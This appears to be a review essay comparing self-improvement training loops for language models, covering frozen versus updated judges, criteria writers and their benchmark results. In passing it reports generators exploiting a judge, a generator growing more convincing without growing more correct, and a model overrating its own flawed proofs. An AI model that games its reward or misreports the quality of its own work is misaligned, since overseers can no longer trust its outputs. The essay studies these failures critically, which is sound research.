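The loop has three roles. A task-setter (the paper's "Challenger") writes requests, a generator (the "Solver") answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The task-setter and the generator start as copies of the same Qwen3 base model, with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from a different family. Each round has three stages:

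1. The task-setter trains for 5 steps. It earns more when the judge gives the generator's answers low scores, and loses reward for repetitive or badly formatted tasks.
2. The task-setter writes a larger batch of tasks, and the loop keeps those on which the scores of the generator's answers vary most. The generator trains on them for 15 steps, with the judge's scores as its reward.
3. The judge trains for 8 steps on new pairs of answers, about 500 pairs in all.

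In half of the judge's pairs, the generator and the task-setter answer the same task. The generator's answer counts as better because the generator has been trained to answer tasks, while the task-setter has only been trained to make them difficult.

For the other half, the task-setter splits a task into three to five subtasks, the generator answers each one, and the task-setter combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the generator's answer to the whole task in one go. These pairs are meant to show the judge answers that are better than the generator's usual work. Without them, the judge would only learn to tell the generator's answers from a weaker writer's, and might not recognize when the generator improved.

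#### Are the orderings right?

Neither ordering uses the judge's scores, but either could still be wrong. For the experiments with the 4B generator, Chu and colleagues checked the orderings by having Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in every training pair. They showed it each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, and left out ties.

The first kind of pair remained fairly reliable. The generator's answer won 87.9% of comparisons in the first round and about 66% later. Chu and colleagues attribute the drop to harder tasks, on which neither model does well.

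For the second kind, the combined answer won only 21.1% of comparisons in the first round and stayed below half through the third, presumably because the generator couldn't yet solve the subtasks reliably. It won more than half from the fourth round and about 70% to 80% later on.

The two kinds of pair each supplied half of the training data, so by Opus's verdicts only about 54.5% of the labels were right in the first round, little better than chance. Late in training, about 70% were right. Chu and colleagues conclude that the judge always had a usable signal, because one kind of pair was reliable when the other wasn't. This is too generous to the early rounds, because the loop had no way to identify the reliable half. Only an outside model that took no part in training showed that the subtask pairs were unreliable.

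The judge could also learn to recognize how an answer was made instead of how good it is. The design partly protects against this because the task-setter writes the rejected answer in the first kind of pair but assembles the chosen answer in the second, so the judge can't do well on both simply by favouring one model's style. It could still learn to favour answers that look assembled from parts.

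#### What updating added

The table gives average scores for the 4B generator. The first column covers mathematics, general reasoning and following precise instructions, where a program can largely check the result. The second covers chat and creative writing, graded by other language models.

| | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| 8B judge, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
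| 8B judge, updated on generator-over-task-setter pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| 8B judge, updated on subtask pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| 8B judge, updated on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3B judge, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3B judge, updated on both | 52.62 | 22.33 |

Updating the judge helped in all four comparisons between a frozen judge and a fully updated one. It mattered most on open-ended tasks, where training with the frozen 8B judge produced 60% of the improvement that training with the updated one did, compared with 82% on checkable tasks.

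The choice of judge mattered almost as much as updating it. On open-ended tasks, the smaller frozen judge beat the larger one by 3.2 points, while updating added 4.4 points for the larger judge and 2.8 for the smaller. Chu and colleagues give one score for each setting, so it is hard to know how much these numbers would vary across repeated runs.

The subtask pairs also worked surprisingly well alone. In the main experiment, most of their labels were wrong for three rounds, yet a judge trained only on such pairs led to better results than a frozen one. The later, more accurate pairs may have made up for the early ones. Or a judge that keeps changing may be harder to exploit, whatever it learns, because the generator must keep adapting to it. A loop that updated the judge on randomly ordered pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

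#### Ten rounds without a decline

The updated loop improved on both kinds of task in all ten rounds of the experiment. Two earlier methods that Chu and colleagues ran for comparison, R-Zero and G-Zero, peaked in the second round. R-Zero rewards the answer that most of the generator's attempts agree on.

J-Zero ran for ten rounds, which is long for this field, but its generator trained for only 150 steps in total. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Steps in the two experiments aren't equivalent, but J-Zero may not have run long enough to reach the same collapse.

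The stopping rule also favours steady runs. Chu and colleagues stopped a method when its average on either kind of task began to fall, and kept the checkpoint from before the fall. They measured the fall on the same benchmarks that they report. This rule ends a loop at its first dip, even if the loop would have recovered.

The gains were much smaller with a different generator. The overall average of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, rose from 30.55 to 31.67, compared with 30.98 under R-Zero.

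#### Did the judge itself improve?

Chu and colleagues tested the judge after every round on RM-Bench, a fixed set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Each pair is easy, normal or hard depending on the answers' style. The better answer is presented more elaborately than the other in easy pairs and more plainly in hard pairs.

| RM-Bench accuracy | Before the loop | After ten rounds |
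|---|---|---|
| Overall | 92.61% | 93.95% |
| Hard pairs | 85.08% | 89.85% |
| Easy pairs | 97.40% | 96.66% |

Accuracy on normal pairs barely changed. The judge made about a third fewer mistakes on hard pairs, which is good evidence that it was not learning to favour elaborate, assembled-looking answers. It did slightly worse on easy pairs, which is consistent with relying less on style, because style happens to favour the correct answer in those pairs.

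The judge improved most in chat, by 3.7 points, and most of the tasks in the loop were also chat tasks. It improved least in safety, where it was already right 98.69% of the time.

This is clearer evidence that the judge improves than the first self-rewarding experiments provided, but it comes from a fixed test set. Chu and colleagues say that the frozen judge failed because its scores stopped separating the generator's good answers from its bad ones. They infer this from where the scores levelled off. Comparing the frozen and updated judges' verdicts with Opus's on each round's pairs could have tested it directly.

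#### What the judge already knew

The judge in J-Zero starts with a good deal of outside information, although the loop itself uses no outside tasks or labels and J-Zero's full name describes judge training "from zero data". The judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, was trained on preference pairs that people and AI systems had curated together, and it judged more than 92% of RM-Bench pairs correctly before the first round. In the main analysis, it was also twice the size of the generator.

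The loop therefore improved a judge that was already good. This result doesn't show whether the loop could build a good judge from a model that had never learned to judge, or whether the judge would keep improving if it shared the generator's weights, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop. With shared weights, an update that improved the model's judging might damage its answers, or the reverse. Chu and colleagues suggest trying such a shared model in future work.

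### Training both skills in one model

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains one model, Qwen3-8B, as both generator and judge, with no separate reward model. The model writes four answers to each prompt, then compares every pair four times, twice in each order, for a total of 24 verdicts. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, with a correction that ignores pairs of very different length and gives shorter winners a higher reward.

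The judge's reward comes from the same verdicts, which together imply a ranking of the four answers. The judge gets +1 for each verdict that agrees with that ranking and −1 for each that doesn't. It therefore learns from its own combined ranking, which is likely to be somewhat better than any single verdict because occasional errors cancel out.

#### What the judge's reward measures

The average reward for judging rose from 0.45 to about 0.6 during training. If no answers tie in the ranking, this means agreement rose from about 73% to 80%. Ou and colleagues take the rise as a sign of reliable judgments, but the reward measures only how consistent the judge is with itself.

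Even as a measure of consistency, it has a misleading zero point, because each verdict helps set the ranking it is then checked against. If we ignore the length correction, a judge that tossed a coin for all 24 verdicts would score about 0.29 on average, not zero.

The reward discourages some faults. A judge that always picks the answer shown first contradicts itself when the order changes, so its four answers tie and it gets no reward. But a judge that always picks the more ornate answer never contradicts itself and gets the maximum reward of 1. Measuring accuracy against human rankings or known answers during training would have shown whether the model was becoming consistent by judging well or by applying a fixed bias.

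#### What it did for the generator

Ou and colleagues removed each reward in turn. They also reran the self-rewarding and meta-rewarding methods on the same model, without the initial training on human-made examples. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 52.37% | 55.07% |
| SERL | 59.90% | 69.88% |
| SERL without the judge's reward | 54.50% | 65.47% |
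| SERL without the generator's reward | 51.47% | 54.95% |
| Self-rewarding, best round | 51.29% | 53.69% |
| Meta-rewarding, best round | 54.73% | 55.93% |

Rewarding the judge helped the generator, though how much depends on the measure. The judge's reward accounts for 5.4 of the 7.5 points gained on the length-controlled measure, but only 4.4 of the 14.8 gained on the raw one. GPT-4o also preferred summaries and stories from the full version to those from the version without the judge's reward.

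The experiment compares a judge trained on judging with one that changes only as a side effect of learning to answer. Neither judge is frozen. The model without the judge's reward still judged with its latest weights, so its judging could improve or decay.

The reruns also test the older methods on a newer, stronger model. Self-rewarding never rose above the starting point in three rounds. Meta-rewarding gained 2.4 points in its first round, then lost nearly all of that gain, ending its fourth round at 52.45%. Both methods depend on the model grading answers well one at a time. The reruns left out the examples that had taught earlier models to do this, which may have put both methods at a disadvantage.

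Training only the judge did not improve the generator. When Chen, Wang and colleagues trained models to judge mathematics, the models also became better at solving it, but they were rewarded using known answers. Practice at being consistent may teach a model little that helps it answer.

### Freezing the judge and training its criteria

A third design keeps the judge frozen but changes the criteria it uses. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) has Qwen3-8B write both the answers and a short list of weighted criteria for each question. A much smaller frozen model, Qwen3-1.7B, then scores the answers against the criteria. Training alternates between 50 steps on answering and 50 steps on writing criteria.

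A set of criteria earns reward for widening the gap between the frozen judge's scores for a better and a worse answer. This requires pairs in which the better answer is already known. Li and colleagues get most of their results from pairs ordered by time, in which the current model's answer counts as better than one it wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier.

That assumption is riskier than either of J-Zero's. The criteria come to reward whatever distinguishes later answers from earlier ones, which is real improvement if training is going well, but greater skill at exploiting the judge if the generator has started to do that. Zhou's generator became more convincing over two rounds without becoming more correct, and this method would still have labelled its later answers as better.

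Li and colleagues also tried two sources of pairs that don't depend on time. In one, the model guesses which question an answer was written for, then answers the guessed question, and the new answer counts as worse than the original. In the other, an answer written with the criteria in view counts as better than one written without them. Each source alone gave an average score of 68.6% over 12 benchmarks, close to the 69.3% from pairs ordered by time.

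#### How the criteria changed

The model's criteria became longer and more specific with training. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model's criteria included whether the answer "correctly calculates the maximum area". The trained model's criteria put 80% of the weight on whether the answer was 144. The share of criteria containing specific expected values rose from 6.9% to 19.3%.

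The 8B model writes the criteria after seeing the question but not the answer to be judged. In effect, it solves the problem, and the 1.7B model only has to check whether the answer matches. This resembles Zhou's remedy of making a judge commit to its own answer first, which sharply reduced false approvals. As with that remedy, if the expected value is wrong, the criteria penalize correct answers. Because the same weights write the answers and the criteria, the model may often make the same mistake in both.

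#### Accurate judges and useful ones

Li and colleagues compared several sources of reward, using each for 500 steps of training on answers. They also tested each judge, with its criteria if it had any, on RewardBench 2, a set of known preferences on which guessing scores roughly 25%.

| Source of reward | Judge accuracy | Generator's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model, frozen, no criteria | 86.4% | 59.7% |
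| Criteria from GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 66.7% |
| Criteria from untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 67.5% |
| Criteria writer trained first, then frozen (better of two versions) | 46.0% | 68.3% |
| Criteria writer trained alongside the generator | 46.0% | 69.3% |

By far the most accurate judge produced by far the weakest generator. This judge belongs to the same series of reward models as J-Zero's, which worked fairly well in that loop even when frozen. But J-Zero trained its generator for at most 150 steps, so a frozen reward model of this kind may help a generator at first and harm it later, as Li and colleagues suspect.

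With criteria from the untrained model, the small judge scored at about chance on RewardBench 2, yet the generator trained with it did nearly as well as any other. Either RewardBench 2 is a poor measure of the judging that matters for training, or much of the generator's score came from something other than accurate judging. The generator's score before training would help to decide between these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include it.

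Li and colleagues conclude that criteria must evolve with the generator, but their evolving criteria beat criteria that they trained first and then froze by only 1 point. Changing the size of the frozen judge made a larger difference, with no clear trend: the result was 67.9% with a 0.6B judge, 69.3% with 1.7B, 66.5% with 4B and 69.0% with 14B. Another account of the method, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, reports 70.0% with the 0.6B judge. Small differences between runs are probably weak evidence here.

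The stronger finding is that training the criteria writer at all seems to help. When the finished criteria writer was frozen and used to train other models, its criteria beat GPT-4.1's by 0.8 points on Qwen3-4B and 1.2 on Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues tracked how the wording of the criteria changed over training, but their main results give accuracy only for the finished version, so they don't show whether judging kept pace with generation during training.

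### Doing without the judge's score

A loop could try to avoid judges if they are the weak point. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a proposer to write a request and a short hint. The generator answers once with the hint and once without it. The hinted answer is the chosen one in a DPO pair, so the generator learns to write as if it had received the hint.

No model scores the answers, but the proposer needs a reward of its own. It gets one by measuring how much the hint changes the generator's opinion of its original answer $a$:

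$$
\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\log p(a_t \mid \text{request}) - \log p(a_t \mid \text{request, hint})\bigr].
$$

Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), and each probability also depends on the tokens before it. A $\delta$ of 0.05, typical of the pairs used in training, means the hint makes each token of the original answer about 5% less likely on average.

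A large $\delta$ shows only that the hint made the original answer seem less likely to the model. Huang and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the request is hard and the hint informative, but a confidently wrong hint would have the same effect. In that case, the loop would train the generator to prefer the worse answer. The paper's guarantee of improvement assumes that such mislabelled pairs are rare.

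Large values of $\delta$ also caused problems, partly because some hints gave the solution away. Huang and colleagues reward the proposer for a high $\delta$ but train the generator only on the half of the pairs with the lowest $\delta$. Training on the upper half instead raised the average only from 33.95% to 34.04%.

| Average over seven measures | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
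| Qwen3-8B-Base | 33.95% | 34.96% | 35.43% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.77% | 43.08% | 43.90% |

These gains are small, and two rounds are too few to show much about whether the loop would last. The most notable changes were on AlpacaEval, where Llama rose from 24.12% to 27.86% but Qwen slipped from 8.94% to 8.47%. The loop had no judge whose accuracy could be measured, but an outside model could have checked how often the hinted answer was better, as Opus did for J-Zero.

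When Chu and colleagues ran G-Zero, which uses no judge, on Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored lower than J-Zero with a frozen judge, by 5.3 points on checkable tasks and 5.5 on open-ended ones. Avoiding the judge removed one source of error, but it also seems to have lost much of the useful signal.

### Judges that learn from outside labels

The laboratories that have described updated judges in large models relied on outside labels. Shao and colleagues retrained DeepSeekMath-V2's judge of mathematical proofs in every round. They began with 17,503 competition problems and had mathematicians label a sample of proofs and analyses, though the paper doesn't report how many of either. Automated labelling replaced the experts in the last two rounds, but it depended on a judge and a meta-judge trained on the experts' labels.

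Each role also builds on the other's training. In each round, the team trained the judge first, then trained the generator starting from the judge's weights. From the second round on, the judge started from a model that combined judging and generation skills.

Inheriting those weights doesn't by itself make a generator honest about its own work. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, the generator tended to declare the proof correct even where the separate judge easily found errors. Shao and colleagues therefore made honest assessment part of the reward:

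$$
R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.
$$

Here $s$ is the judge's mark for the proof, $s'$ is the generator's own mark for it, and $m$ is the meta-judge's score for the generator's written assessment. A generator that writes a worthless proof and gives it full marks earns 0. If it gives that proof a mark of 0 and explains the failure well, it earns 0.24. A flawless proof with an accurate assessment earns 1.

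The finished model could pick out its own better proofs. On difficult olympiad problems, the attempts it marked highest scored well above its average attempt, though those scores came from the team's own judge. Human experts separately confirmed complete solutions to 11 of the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition, and a nearly complete solution to the twelfth. The results show that a loop with an updated judge can reach a high level, but not how much the updating contributed, because Shao and colleagues report neither a run with a frozen judge nor the judge's accuracy from round to round.

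#### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

Proofs are hard to grade, but experts can usually agree about them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model uses a different method for open-ended requests. According to *Kimi K2*, a researcher's summary of the company's 2025 report, the model first learned to act as a critic from a mix of open-source and in-house preference data. It then ranks its own answers in pairs against several sets of criteria, some written by people.

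During reinforcement learning, the critic also trains on the model's latest answers to tasks whose results a program can check. Because the program labels these answers independently of the critic, the critic can learn about new kinds of mistake as they appear. It is uncertain how well this learning transfers to tasks a program can't check. A critic that has learned to catch a wrong calculation may not notice that a letter of condolence is tactless. Testing the critic with and without the updates on fresh human comparisons of open-ended answers would show how much transfers.

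Newer methods often still depend on people, but less visibly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes several that train a criteria writer together with a judge or a generator. One of these, Rubric-ARM, trains the criteria writer and the judge in turn, but Li and colleagues note that it needs labelled preferences. Baichuan-M2, a medical model, generates its own criteria, but the survey points out that medical records, conversations and existing standards still determine what its evaluator learns to score highly.

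### How often should the judge change?

A judge can be frozen for part of training and updated later, so the two categories overlap. J-Zero freezes its judge while the task-setter and generator train, and updates it only between rounds. SERL updates its judge at every step. *RECURSE* updates its meta-judge at every step too, along with the judge, but a larger frozen meta-judge did about as well on most tests.

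Updating a judge in stages lets developers test each new version before the generator starts learning from it. *Reward Engine* (2026) does this by searching for counterexamples that expose faults in an evaluator and accepting a repair only if the repaired version also passes the cases collected so far. The evaluator then stays frozen while in use. Such a check might have caught J-Zero's unreliable subtask pairs in the first three rounds, if the collected cases had included some with labels from outside the loop.

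The best interval between switches is still unclear. In *EvoLM*, switching between the generator and the criteria writer every 2 steps gave an average score of 67.9%, compared with 69.3% for every 50 steps and 68.7% for every 100 steps.
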